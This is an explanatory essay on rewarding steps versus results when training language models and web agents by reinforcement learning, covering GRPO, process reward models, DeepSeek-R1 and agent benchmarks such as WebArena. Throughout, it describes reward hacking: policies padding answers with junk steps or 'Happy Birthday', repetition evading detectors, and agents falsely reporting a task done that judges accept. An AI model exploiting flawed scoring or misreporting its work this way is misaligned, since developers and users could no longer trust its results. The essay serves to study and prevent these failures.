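# Whether the case against learned step rewards in mathematics carries over to web and tool-use agents

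## Rewards for steps and rewards for results

Reinforcement learning trains an AI model by trial and error. The model attempts a task, a scoring procedure gives the attempt a number called a reward, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers use it to make large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT, better at work that takes many steps. They can reward only the result, or they can also reward the steps that lead to it. In mathematics, the developers of reasoning models mostly settled on rewarding results, and they stopped training on learned step-by-step scores mainly because models learned to exploit them. It is less clear whether the same choice suits agents, which are models that browse websites, click buttons and call software tools for a user.

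### A sum and a refund

Suppose a model is given a mathematics problem with a known answer, such as finding the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 7. It can reach the answer in four steps: the multiples run from 7 to 98, there are 14 of them, their average is 52.5, and 14 times 52.5 is 735.

A customer might ask an agent to go to a shop's website, find the order with a blue water bottle in it, request a refund for the bottle, and change nothing else. One way to do this takes 12 actions. The agent (1) opens the account page, (2) opens the list of past orders, (3) moves to the second page of the list, (4) opens an order that turns out to be the wrong one, (5) goes back, (6) opens the right order, (7) clicks "return items", (8) ticks the bottle, (9) picks a reason from a menu, (10) selects the original payment card, (11) submits the request and (12) tells the customer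 that the request has been submitted.

Researchers test agents on tasks very similar to this one. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. In one retail task, a customer wants to return a water bottle from a larger order. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) provides working copies of a shop, a discussion forum and other sites, along with 812 tasks for agents to carry out on them.

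### The vocabulary

The policy is the model being trained, viewed as a rule for choosing the next action. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) defines it as a function from each state of the environment to a probability distribution over actions. For the sum, the state is the problem plus the lines written so far, and the action is the next line. For the refund, the agent chooses its next action based on the request, the current page and the history of what it has seen and done. It can do what a person can do in a browser, such as click, type, scroll and switch tabs. The agent sees the shop's web pages but not the database behind them, where any refund request would be recorded.

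A trajectory is the full record of the observations, reasoning and actions in one attempt. A step is a unit of the trajectory that can be scored, here a line of the solution or one of the 12 actions. A step is larger than a token, the word fragment that a language model produces one at a time. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) describes an agent's decisions on two levels, as a sequence of turns with the environment and a sequence of tokens within each turn.

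An outcome reward is one score for the whole trajectory, based on its result. For the sum, it is 1 if the final answer is 735 and 0 otherwise, whatever the lines above it contain. Suppose an attempt states that there are 15 multiples and that their average is 49. Both statements are false, but 15 times 49 is 735, so the attempt earns the full reward. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) lists rewarding faulty steps as a weakness of outcome scoring, along with the score being coarse and late.

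For the refund, the outcome reward is 1 if the shop's database ends up with a refund request for the bottle and no other change. Yao and colleagues score their tasks in nearly the same way. The reward is 1 if the final database is identical to the single correct one and the agent's messages contain the facts the customer needed, and 0 otherwise. They point out that an agent can still score 1 if it returns an item without first getting the confirmation that the shop's rules require.

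A step reward, also called a process reward, is a score for a single step. A process reward model (PRM) is a model trained or prompted to produce these scores. In the simplest design described in *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), the PRM takes the task and the steps so far and outputs a number between 0 and 1 for the latest step. Other PRMs write a critique before they score.

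The meaning of a step's score varies. In the mathematical tradition, Lambert notes, the label records whether the step is correct, not necessarily whether the solution is on the right path, so the line "there are 15 multiples" should get a low score. Choudhury instead defines an agent's PRM as an estimate of the reward still to come if the agent takes this action and then carries on as it usually does. By that definition, opening the wrong order in step 4 of the refund lowers the score only slightly, since the agent can go back.

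PRMs can also be used outside training. A developer can have a finished model produce several candidate solutions and keep the one with the best step scores, which leaves the policy unchanged. Training on the scores is riskier because every update pushes the policy towards whatever the PRM rates highly.

Either a rule-based evaluator or a success judge can decide whether an attempt succeeded. A rule-based evaluator is a program that runs fixed checks, such as comparing an answer with 735 or inspecting a database. A success judge is a model that decides by reading the trajectory.

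Reward hacking is gaining reward by exploiting flaws in the scoring, without doing the task better. If a PRM gives high scores to lines that confidently restate the problem, training will produce more of those lines without producing more correct answers. If a success judge relies too heavily on step 12, an agent can earn the reward by announcing a refund it never requested. According to Choudhury, a policy comes to exploit a PRM when the policy has drifted far from the attempts on which the PRM trained, or when the PRM trained on too few attempts. Programs have flaws too. A program that checked only whether the browser ended on the confirmation page would reward an agent for typing in that page's address.

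### Sparse or dense, rule-based or learned

Discussions of step rewards often conflate how often rewards arrive (sparse or dense) with what computes them (a rule or a learned model). Both sparse and dense rewards can be either rule-based or learned.

| | Rule-based (a program computes it) | Learned (a model computes it) |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse (one reward at the end) | Sum: compare the final answer with 735. Refund: compare the final database with the correct one. | Sum: a model rates the finished solution. Refund: a success judge reads the trajectory. |
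| Dense (a reward at each step) | Sum: a program recomputes the arithmetic in every line. Refund: a program gives credit when the right order opens, when only the bottle has a tick, and so on. | Sum: a PRM scores every line. Refund: a PRM scores every action. |

Dense rewards, which score every step, don't have to come from a learned model. Lambert introduces reinforcement learning with a thermostat that earns a point at every moment when the room is within two degrees of its target, a reward that can be computed from a thermometer reading. Few tasks have such a direct measurement, so a developer who wants a score for every step of an open-ended task usually has to get it from a learned model.

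The best-known statement against learned rewards covers more than PRMs. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the technical report on a Chinese reasoning model, describes rule-based rewards for reasoning tasks and rejects neural reward models, "whether outcome-based or process-based", as open to reward hacking. This objection applies to the whole right-hand column of the table, so it covers a model that judges success as much as a PRM, but not a dense reward computed by a program. If a developer drops an agent's step rewards but has a model decide whether the agent succeeded, the reward becomes sparse but is still learned.

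The columns are also less distinct for web tasks than the table suggests. Most of the checks by Zhou and colleagues are programs that match an answer, a page address, or the content of a page or database, but one uses GPT-4 to judge whether an answer that can take many forms means the same as the reference. *Surfer 2* (2025), a report on a later web agent, describes scoring the same benchmark with page addresses, page content and a majority vote among five model judges. According to *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026), the revised WebArena-Verified instead uses deterministic evaluators that check the agent's answer together with the network traffic its browser produced.

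### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

A reward is only a number. The training algorithm has to turn it into a decision about which behaviour to reinforce, and the usual tool for that is the advantage: how much better an attempt or step scored than some baseline. Older methods trained a second network to estimate the baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the company DeepSeek introduced, does without one. It samples several attempts at the same task and uses their average reward. For attempt i in a group,

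Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s

where rᵢ is the attempt's reward, m is the mean reward of the group and s is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A positive advantage makes the attempt's tokens more likely in future and a negative one makes them less likely. The full method also limits how far one update can move the policy, but those limits leave the advantage itself alone. DeepSeek-R1 trained with 16 attempts per question. The formula carries over to agents as it stands: *DeepDiver* (2025) uses it to train a model that searches the open web.

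Suppose the policy attempts the refund eight times, with a rule-based outcome reward, and succeeds twice.

| Attempt | What happened | Reward | Advantage of every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refund requested, after opening a wrong order on the way | 1 | +1.73 |
| 2 | Refund requested with no detour | 1 | +1.73 |
| 3 | Right order, but the wrong item ticked | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 | Refund requested, and the delivery address changed as well | 0 | −0.58 |
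| 5 | Everything right up to step 10, then no submission | 0 | −0.58 |
| 6, 7, 8 | Order never found | 0 | −0.58 |

The mean is 2/8, or 0.25, and the standard deviation is about 0.433. A success therefore gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73, and a failure gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. (Statisticians have a second convention for the standard deviation, which would give 1.62 and −0.54; *OR Else* (2026) notes that GRPO's estimate depends on which one a developer picks.)

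In the last column, the pointless visit to the wrong order in attempt 1 gets +1.73, the same as submitting the request. In attempt 5 the agent took ten useful steps but left out the eleventh, and training discourages all ten as strongly as the fruitless searching in attempt 6. *VeriGate* (2026) makes the general point that, with outcome rewards alone, GRPO gives all steps of a trajectory the same advantage and has no explicit mechanism for credit assignment, that is, for determining which steps caused the success or failure.

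Repetition makes up for some of this. If visits to wrong orders are more common in failed attempts than in successful ones, their average advantage over many groups will fall below that of going straight to the right order, and the policy will shift accordingly. But a group has to contain both successes and failures to teach anything. When all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (Implementations add a small constant to the denominator so that the division still works.)

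Dividing by the standard deviation also changes how much weight each task gets. A lone success among eight attempts gets an advantage of +2.65, while each of four successes among eight gets only +1. Lambert describes this as a bias towards tasks that the policy almost always fails or almost always solves. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, which would change the advantages in the refund group to +0.75 and −0.25. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) argues that the treatment of the standard deviation is what distinguishes GRPO and two of its well-known relatives from one another. The choice doesn't affect credit assignment, because a wasted click and a decisive one in the same attempt still get the same advantage.

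Step rewards give each step its own advantage. GRPO with process supervision normalises the step scores across the group, then sets each step's advantage to the sum of the normalised scores from that step to the end. If a three-line solution has normalised scores of +0.5, −1.0 and +0.2, its lines get advantages of −0.3, −0.8 and +0.2. The bad middle line gets the largest penalty, and the good opening line gets a smaller one because its advantage includes the middle line's score. Whether this improves training depends on whether the scores are right and stay right once the policy starts to optimise against them.

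### What changes when the model is an agent

Developers based the case against learned step rewards on problems like the sum. That case might hold in full for tasks like the refund. Agents might instead need step rewards more than mathematical models do, be harmed more by their flaws, or both. Three differences between the tasks affect the answer.

Agents' tasks tend to be longer. The sum took four lines, and the refund took 12 actions. Choudhury says the main obstacles to training agents by reinforcement learning are long sequences of decisions and feedback that arrives only at the end. Researchers need to test how much agents can still learn from a single reward at the end as the number of steps grows, and whether a PRM's scores are accurate enough over that many steps to train them better.

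An agent's success is also harder to check than a math answer. Anyone can compare a number with 735, but confirming the refund requires access to the shop's database. Researchers have that access on a simulated site, but outsiders don't on a real one. If no program can determine whether the agent succeeded, a success judge may have to, which makes the outcome reward a learned one too.

Finally, an agent's actions have effects outside the model. A false line in the sum affects only the text after it. Step 11 of the refund creates a record in the shop's systems, and the stray change of address in attempt 4 could send the customer's next parcel to the wrong house. The address change is a side effect, meaning a change to the world that was not part of the task. A step reward could in principle penalise it when it happens, but a badly calibrated one could reward it.

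## The case against learned step rewards in mathematics

The best-known case from a developer against learned step rewards is one paragraph of *DeepSeek-R1*. It appears in a section on unsuccessful attempts in the January 2025 version, and a longer, later version repeats it almost unchanged. The paragraph lists three limitations of process reward models (PRMs). DeepSeek's researchers add that their failures do not show that PRMs can't produce a good reasoning model. The argument also depends on a premise that is not on the list, that a model can learn well enough from a check of its final answer.

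### Four premises

**Steps are hard to define.** In the sum from the previous section, each line was a step. Reasoning models write much longer solutions. The mathematical examples in R1's fine-tuning data average about 6,100 tokens, and text of that kind includes half-finished ideas, checks and restarts, so someone has to decide where one step ends and the next begins. If the training method adds up the step scores, dividing the same solution into more steps can raise its total.

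**A step's correctness is hard to label.** DeepSeek's researchers write that human labelling does not scale and that labels made by models may not be good enough. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a common automatic method in which a model continues the solution N times from a given step, and the step's label is the fraction of continuations that reach the known answer. Some continuations may notice that "there are 15 multiples" is false, correct it and reach the right answer, which raises the false line's label. An appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* adds that models that reason at length often revise or contradict what they wrote earlier, so an unfinished solution is a poor guide to the final reward. The appendix makes this point about the second network that older training methods use to estimate a baseline, but it counts against any score meant to predict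 success from a partial solution.

**The policy learns to exploit flaws in a learned step reward.** The developer then has to collect new labels and retrain the PRM, which takes more compute and complicates training.

**A reliable outcome check makes step rewards unnecessary.** The support for this unlisted premise is DeepSeek's training result. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, only on rule-based rewards for the final answer and the output format. The model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek concludes that in its experiments the advantages of a process reward model (PRM) were limited compared with the computation it added, but gives no figures for either.

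### What DeepSeek documented

*DeepSeek-R1* is inconsistent about how certain reward hacking is. It says that a learned reward model "may suffer from reward hacking" when explaining R1-Zero's rewards, but its list of limitations says that a PRM "inevitably leads to" it. The January version gives no data for either claim and cites earlier work for the second.

The later version does document one case of reward hacking. A reward model for helpfulness, trained on ranked answers, gave one score to the final part of each response. The training curve shows this reward rising while the policy's performance on Codeforces programming problems falls. This is good evidence that a learned reward can be hacked at scale, but the reward was sparse, and DeepSeek presents no data showing that a step reward was hacked.

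DeepSeek still used some learned rewards. R1's second stage of reinforcement learning kept rule-based rewards for mathematics, code and logic, and added learned preference rewards for general requests only in the last 400 of its 1,700 training updates. The researchers also trust a model to compare a short answer with a reference answer. They consider this, like rule-based rewards, a robust defence against reward hacking, but say it carries over poorly to open-ended tasks. So they most distrusted models that judged without a reference answer, whether they were judging steps or whole responses.

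### Paid by the step

For controlled evidence on step rewards one has to look elsewhere. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained a small open model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, on mathematics questions and varied only the reward. One run used a check of the final answer. Another added a PRM's score for every step. Leaving out a penalty for drifting from the original model, the second run maximised

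R = 5C + (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_K)

where C is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise, pₖ is the PRM's score for step k, between 0 and 1, and K is the number of steps.

The policy learned to write more steps. In one example, about the tenth term of a number sequence, it wrote five vague lines such as "Establish formula" and "Solve", all scored above 0.9, followed by a long run of steps that each contained a single word or an emoji. The PRM scored the junk steps shown by Gao and colleagues between 0.12 and 0.20. Because even these low scores were positive, every extra step increased the total, which reached 146.42. At 0.12 a step, 42 junk steps add slightly more reward than a correct answer.

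The labels probably contributed. To train the PRM, the researchers had a larger model continue each partial solution eight times and labelled the latest step correct if any continuation reached the right answer. When a pointless step follows good work, the larger model can usually still reach the right answer, so the step is labelled correct. These labels therefore teach a PRM to recognise steps that ruin a solution, but little about steps that contribute nothing.

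Gao and colleagues propose two repairs. Clip subtracts a threshold η from each score and replaces any positive result with zero:

rₖ = min(pₖ − η, 0)

A good step then earns nothing, a bad step costs something, and no number of extra steps can raise the total. Delta replaces each score by its difference from the next one:

rₖ = pₖ − pₖ₊₁ for k < K − 1
rₖ = pₖ for k = K − 1
rₖ = 0 for k = K

These rewards sum to p₁, however long the solution is, because the intermediate scores cancel. (Potential-based shaping relies on a similar cancellation.) The rewards from step k to the end likewise sum to pₖ, so a step gets credit for its own score but not for those of later steps. The last step gets no PRM reward because the answer check already covers it.

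| Reward during training | Accuracy on the MATH test set (%) |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 24.90 |
| Answer check only | 30.58 |
| Answer check + summed step scores | 11.16 (after 1 pass through the data) |
| Answer check + normalised step scores | 29.66 after 2 passes, 12.36 after 5 |
| Answer check + Clip | 30.30 |
| Answer check + Delta | 30.68 |
| Answer check + Clip and Delta | 31.44 |

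The normalised scores in the fourth row are computed in much the same way as those in GRPO's process supervision. Normalising only delayed the damage. Clip and Delta prevented it over five passes, but together they beat the plain answer check by less than one percentage point. Adding the repaired step rewards also helped five other models, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, on nearly every measure, though most of the gains were again modest. The strongest of these models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, went from 83.30% to 83.38% on MATH when it gave its single most likely answer. These results make only a weak case for using a PRM where an answer check exists, but they show that the worst of the failure came from how the training added up the scores.

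### The sum and the minimum

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, go further and call the summing the main cause of hacking. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the value of a step is the expected total of the rewards from that step onwards,

Q(sₜ, aₜ) = E[ Σ γ^(i−t) pᵢ ], summed over i ≥ t

where sₜ is the state, aₜ is the step taken in it, and the discount factor γ can make later rewards count for less. Their method, PURE, replaces the total with the minimum. If w is the step with the lowest score, the return for step t is

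Gₜ = min(pₜ, …, p_K) if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w

The idea comes from the use of PRMs to choose among finished solutions. Developers often rate each solution by its worst step, since a single false line can sink a proof or a calculation. In practice PURE approximates the minimum by multiplying each score by a weight,

pᵢ* = pᵢ · exp(−pᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−pⱼ/T)

With a small temperature T (the experiments use 0.1), nearly all the weight falls on the lowest score, and the rest of the training code can stay as it is.

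Suppose a solution has five real steps, each with a score of 0.9, and the policy appends 20 filler steps. The PRM might fail to notice the filler and give it 0.9 as well, or it might notice and give it 0.2. With no discounting and the threshold η set to 0.9, the totals are:

| Rule | Five real steps | With 20 filler steps at 0.9 | With 20 filler steps at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4.5 | 22.5 | 8.5 |
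| Clip | 0 | 0 | −14 |
| Difference of adjacent scores (Delta) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Minimum | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

Filler raises the total reward under the sum, whether or not the PRM detects it, but never under the other rules. In the middle column, filler doesn't lower the reward under those rules either, so the policy has no incentive to drop it. In the last column, Clip and the minimum penalise filler, while Delta leaves the total unchanged and gives filler steps less credit than real ones. Changing the formula removes the incentive to add steps, but the rest depends on whether the PRM's scores are right.

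Cheng and colleagues had a respectable PRM by the standards of the time. They trained it on PRM800K, a collection of step labels written by people. When it chose among 1,024 candidate answers per question on MATH, the choice was right 62.6% of the time, against 57.4% for a majority vote. On ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step, it averaged 57.5 out of 100, one point above the best earlier PRM. (The score combines accuracy on solutions that contain an error with accuracy on solutions that don't.)

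They then used this PRM to train three Qwen models on about 8,000 problems. When they summed its step scores, training collapsed at update 25, even with an added check of the final answer. By update 80, the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model averaged around 30% on five benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training. The PRM tended to score planning higher than the working that followed, and the policy learned to plan without solving anything.

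With the minimum, the same model reached 49.3% when trained only on the PRM's scores and 48.3% when trained only on answer checks. Training on the PRM's scores also took only about 30% as many updates to reach the same accuracy on one benchmark. This is the best evidence in mathematics that dense rewards can speed up learning.

Every run that relied only on the PRM was eventually hacked, the 7-billion-parameter one at update 270. The policy began answering with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The PRM reads from left to right, so its score for an opening line doesn't depend on whether a solution follows. Taking the minimum step reward doesn't prevent this, and it even favours very short responses, because an extra step can lower the minimum but never raise it. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model for more than 10,000 updates on rule-based rewards. Both teams used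 512 sampled solutions per update, so update 270 is very early in a run of that length. The 49.3% also comes from the best checkpoint, and finding that checkpoint requires a set of problems with known answers.

Cheng and colleagues got a more stable run by giving the policy answer checks on a tenth of the problems and PRM scores on all of them. They report an average accuracy of 53.3%, five points above answer checks alone, but almost all of the gain comes from AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems. The three kinds of training average within a point of one another on the other four benchmarks. The stability matters more than the accuracy because it suggests that a few reliable outcome checks can keep a PRM usable for longer.

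Training can collapse even with this mixture, as it did at update 365 when the researchers doubled the weight of the step rewards on another model. The collapse began with long, repetitive responses that passed the answer check because they ended in the right answer. Within five updates the policy had learned to repeat itself. The researchers tried giving such responses a reward of zero, but the policy learned forms of repetition that their detector missed.

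### What has changed since

DeepSeek has since trained a mathematical model with a learned reward. R1's training data left out proofs because their correctness is hard to determine, and checking a final answer cannot establish that a proof is valid. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to grade proofs. It reads a whole proof, lists the problems it finds, and gives a score of 1 if the proof is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if the logic is sound but there are minor errors, or 0 if there is a fatal flaw.

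The verifier learned from proofs that mathematicians had scored. If its output followed the required format, its reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is the verifier's score and s the expert's. The verifier could therefore earn full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score and inventing the errors. So Shao and colleagues trained a second model, a meta-verifier, to check whether the reported errors exist and justify the score. When they included the meta-verifier's judgement in the reward, the average quality of the verifier's analyses, as rated by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before.

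The researchers then trained the policy on the verifier's scores. As the policy's proofs improved, their errors became harder to spot, so the researchers kept retraining the verifier on new proofs. They labelled these by running the verifier many times on each proof and having the meta-verifier check the reported errors. Each proof got the lowest score that enough confirmed analyses supported, or a 1 if no analysis found a genuine error. In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. The final model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, using a very large amount of computation per problem. Mathematicians graded these proofs, so the results don't depend on the verifier's scores.

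DeepSeek did the retraining and got a much better model, which weakens the objection that retraining takes too many resources. But the reward, though learned, is sparse. The verifier gives one score per proof, so DeepSeek's success is not evidence for step rewards.

*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) also trains its verifier on feedback from a meta-verifier. The verifier checks each proof eight times and accepts it only if every check finds it correct, so it rejects more sound proofs but accepts fewer unsound ones. It scored 82.1 out of 100 on a held-out test, higher than a strong general model, but it still makes many mistakes that a policy could exploit.

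Step rewards without a learned model have also become practical for mathematical proofs written in Lean, a programming language. The language divides a proof into commands called tactics, and its software checks whether each one is valid. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) uses those checks as step rewards and treats every tactic after the first error as wrong too.

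The PRIME method aims to reduce the work of labeling steps and retraining the reward model. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, it derives step rewards from outcome labels alone, so no one has to label steps, and it keeps updating the reward model on the policy's latest attempts. It still requires a way to tell which attempts succeeded, and Cheng and colleagues point out that such methods depend heavily on answer checks.

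Recent work has also made the limits of rule-based rewards clearer. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, sets up a task in which the model must replace six digits with pairs of digits, but a program checks only the last pair. A response that gets only the last pair right earns the same reward as a correct one. A developer can still read such a program and see what it leaves out. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for science, ranks learned verifiers below checks that a computer can execute because testing is the only evidence that a learned verifier is sound.

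### Learned, dense or checkable

Defining steps is difficult for any dense reward, learned or not, because a program that scores each step requires a definition of a step, just as a PRM does. The difficulty disappears when the task is already divided into units, as a Lean proof is, and it does not depend on whether the final answer is known.

Labelling is a problem for both sparse and dense learned rewards. Shao and colleagues needed mathematicians to score whole proofs, and scoring every line would have taken far more work. The usual automatic method labels a step by whether continuations from it succeed, which can't be determined without a known answer. Step labels in mathematics are therefore easiest to produce for the same problems where an answer check already provides a reward.

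The hacking premise combines two faults. First, the scores are wrong, which can happen with any learned reward, as R1's helpfulness model illustrates. Second, training adds the scores up, which is a fault of dense rewards whether or not they are learned. A program that gave one point for every line of correct arithmetic would reward the policy each time it wrote "2 + 2 = 4". Clip, Delta and the minimum address the summing but don't correct the wrong scores, which is why PURE's policy could still get reward for "Happy Birthday". The objection about retraining applies only to learned rewards.

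Only the claim that step rewards are unnecessary depends on having checkable answers. Even with checkable answers, the claim applies only to final accuracy, since PURE's step rewards got the policy to the same accuracy in fewer updates. This claim was probably the main reason for DeepSeek's choice for R1. A PRM that is easy to hack and needs labels that are hard to get is not worth the trouble when comparing the model's numerical answer with the correct one works about as well. DeepSeek had no such comparison for proofs, so it accepted a learned reward and the retraining that came with it.

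## How success is checked on web and computer tasks

Agent tasks have no single check like comparing a final number with the right one in mathematics. A task may end in a changed database, a file on a desktop or a freely worded message, so someone has to write a separate check for each task. On web tasks these checks reject many real successes and accept some failures. The main alternative, a success judge, has usually missed fewer successes but accepted more failures.

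### Inside a rule-based evaluator

*WebChoreArena* (2025), a benchmark of tedious web chores, reuses WebArena's checks on answers, page addresses and page content. The answer check can require an exact match, search for the reference answer anywhere in the agent's final message, or use a language model. After the agent finishes, the content check compares chosen elements of a web page with their expected values. Zhou and colleagues define WebArena's reward over all of the agent's actions and all the states it passes through, but these checks test only the final result.

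For the refund, an evaluator of this type might work as follows:

1. Restore the shop to a known state and let the agent run.
2. Open the order's page and read the return status beside the blue bottle, which should be "refund requested".
3. Read the status of the other items in the order, which should be unchanged.
4. Search the agent's final message for the word "submitted".

The attempt succeeds only if every check passes. *OSWorld* (2024), a benchmark of tasks on a full desktop computer, extends the method to other software. Each task has its own evaluation script, which can read an application's internal files, its settings or data stored online. If the right answer changes over time, such as a paper's citation count, the script fetches the current value when it runs.

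### Good refunds rejected, bad ones accepted

An agent that requests the refund correctly and then writes "I've sent your refund request" fails step 4. It could also fail a stricter evaluator that compares the whole database with a reference copy. The customer never gave a reason for the return, so the agent might have picked "other" from the menu when the reference copy has "no longer needed".

The evaluator can also accept a bad attempt. None of its checks covers the account details, so it would accept attempt 4 from the first section, where the agent requested the refund but also changed the delivery address. If nobody restored the shop between attempts, an agent that never found the order would pass step 2 because of a refund request left by an earlier attempt. *Surfer 2* describes such leftovers as a practical problem with WebArena, where one run can affect the outcome of the next. *Routing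 Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable* (2026) found six successes in its own web experiments that came from accumulated changes to the site.

Both errors affect training. In the group of eight attempts from the first section, two succeeded and each got an advantage of +1.73. If the evaluator rejects one of them, its advantage falls to −0.38 and training discourages a correct refund. If the evaluator instead accepts attempt 4 along with the two real successes, all three get +1.29 and training reinforces the address change.

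Real benchmarks contain both errors. One WebArena task asks for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. In an example from *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), an agent answered in a full sentence naming Acadia National Park and failed because the check required the park's name and nothing else. Another task asks how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that the reference answer is 63 minutes, but that the check that uses a language model accepted an agent's answer of 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive.

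### How often the rules are wrong

AgentRewardBench is the broadest comparison of rules with human judgement on web tasks. Lù and colleagues collected 1,302 trajectories from agents built on four models, using 351 tasks from five benchmarks. Experts labelled each trajectory as a success or a failure, and when two people labelled the same trajectory, they agreed 89.3% of the time. The experts also labelled side effects, which a later section covers.

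The researchers then scored the benchmarks' own rules and 12 success judges against the experts' labels. Precision is the share of accepted trajectories that succeeded, and recall is the share of successful trajectories that the evaluator accepted. The rules had a precision of 83.8% and a recall of 55.9%. The most precise judge, GPT-4o reading the final page as structured text, had a precision of 69.8% and a recall of 83.1%.

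For every 100 real successes, the rules accepted 56, along with about 11 failures, and the judge accepted 83, along with about 36 failures. The judge's precision of 70% means that about 30% of its acceptances were failures. Its false positive rate is the share of all failures that it accepted, which depends on how many failures there were. If there were 300 failures for every 100 successes, accepting 36 of them would be a false positive rate of 12%.

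The rules are also less accurate for some agents than for others. On WebArena, the experts found that the GPT-4o agent succeeded on 42.3% of tasks and the agent built on Qwen2.5-VL on 33.3%. Under the rules, their success rates were 25.6% and 29.5%, which reverses their order.

Evaluators still mark some of newer agents' successes as failures. Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, ran GPT-5.5 in four configurations on 165 WebArena tasks and had people review every run that the evaluator marked as failed. The evaluator had missed between 15.5% and 24.6% of the successes, depending on the configuration. Some answers were right but in the wrong format, the final check missed some changes to the site, and some agents reached a valid result but ended the task in a way the evaluator didn't accept. The reviewers looked only at runs marked as failed,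 so the audit doesn't measure how often the evaluator accepted failures.

Better engineering can remove part of the problem. *Surfer 2* corrected 71 WebArena tasks that had wrong labels. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes WebArena-Verified, a revised release with audited tasks and reference answers. But a stricter check can introduce new errors. For some tasks, WebArena-Verified requires the browser to have sent a particular network request. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) could not apply this check to an agent that works through a site's programming interface instead of its pages. A correct refund requested through the interface would fail this check.

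### When the site changes

Unlike a simulated shop, a real one changes over time. If the shop redesigns its order page and moves the return status to a different element, the evaluator from the refund example will find nothing beside the bottle and reject every attempt, including correct ones. Even if the page stays the same, the order will eventually pass the shop's deadline for returns, and then no agent can complete the task.

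In *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025), Xue, Qi and colleagues sampled 650 tasks from Mind2Web, a 2023 collection of tasks on real websites, and found that 47% were no longer valid or had outdated reference solutions. XLANG Lab, which maintains OSWorld, reports fixing more than 300 issues in it, including changed websites, ambiguous instructions and fragile evaluators. According to the research group Epoch AI, OSWorld's July 2025 release changed most of the task instructions and evaluation functions, and the maintainers have since changed another 10% of the instructions.

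Longer tasks require designers to write more checks. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page describes a successor to OSWorld with 108 tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours and are graded against many weighted checkpoints. Such checkpoints could provide partial credit without a PRM, but designers would have to write and maintain every one.

Models can write the checks, but so far not very reliably. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested programs that models had written to verify agents' work. Between 88% and 96% of the wrong rejections came from programs that rejected every attempt at their task. Such a program is useless but harmless as a training reward, since GRPO learns nothing from a group of identical rewards. Wrong acceptances do more damage. *VeriCUA* (2026) measured a false positive rate of 25.9% for automatically written checks on OSWorld, about the same as for a judge that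 looked at screenshots (27.9%). VeriCUA's own system, which inspects the application before writing its checks, cut the rate to 13.9% but reached a decision on only 78% of the attempts.

### When a rule and a judge disagree

A more recent comparison, *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), favours the judge over rules, whereas AgentRewardBench might suggest that a developer who wants a precise reward should use rules wherever they exist. *SeekJudge* tested a judge built on OpenAI's coding agent Codex on about 1,000 trajectories from OmniGUIRewardBench, a benchmark whose success labels come from rules. The judge and the rules disagreed on 71 trajectories. A person reviewed those 71 without knowing which verdict came from which, and sided with the judge in 48 and with the rules in 23.

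So the rules were wrong on at least about 5% of the trajectories, and the judge on at least 2%. The true figures could be higher, because nobody rechecked the cases where the two agreed. Any test that treats rule-based verdicts as correct also penalizes a judge for correcting the rules' mistakes.

Wan and colleagues put the cost of the judge in this comparison at hundreds of times that of the small judge they trained, and a training run needs a verdict on every attempt. The 48 cases are good evidence that a strong judge can outperform a program, but they don't show that a judge cheap enough for training would.

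### How a success judge reaches a verdict

A success judge receives the task and some record of the attempt, and its errors depend largely on what that record includes. One early design takes the agent's reasoning, its actions and the final screenshot. If a refund task ends on a page that says only "request received", that screenshot doesn't show which item the agent selected. The evaluator that came with WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on live sites, takes up to 30 screenshots and the agent's final message, but not the list of actions.

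An agent's own account of what it did is poor evidence of success. In one of Lù and colleagues' cases, an agent asked to open the product in the second row and second column opened one from the first row and wrote that it was the right one. The judge accepted this. In another, an agent put a box of cereal in the cart without buying it, but the judge's explanation described a purchase.

Xue and colleagues designed WebJudge to deal with both problems. It works in three stages:

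1. A model lists the key points of the task. For the refund, these would be the right order, a refund request for the bottle, and no other changes.
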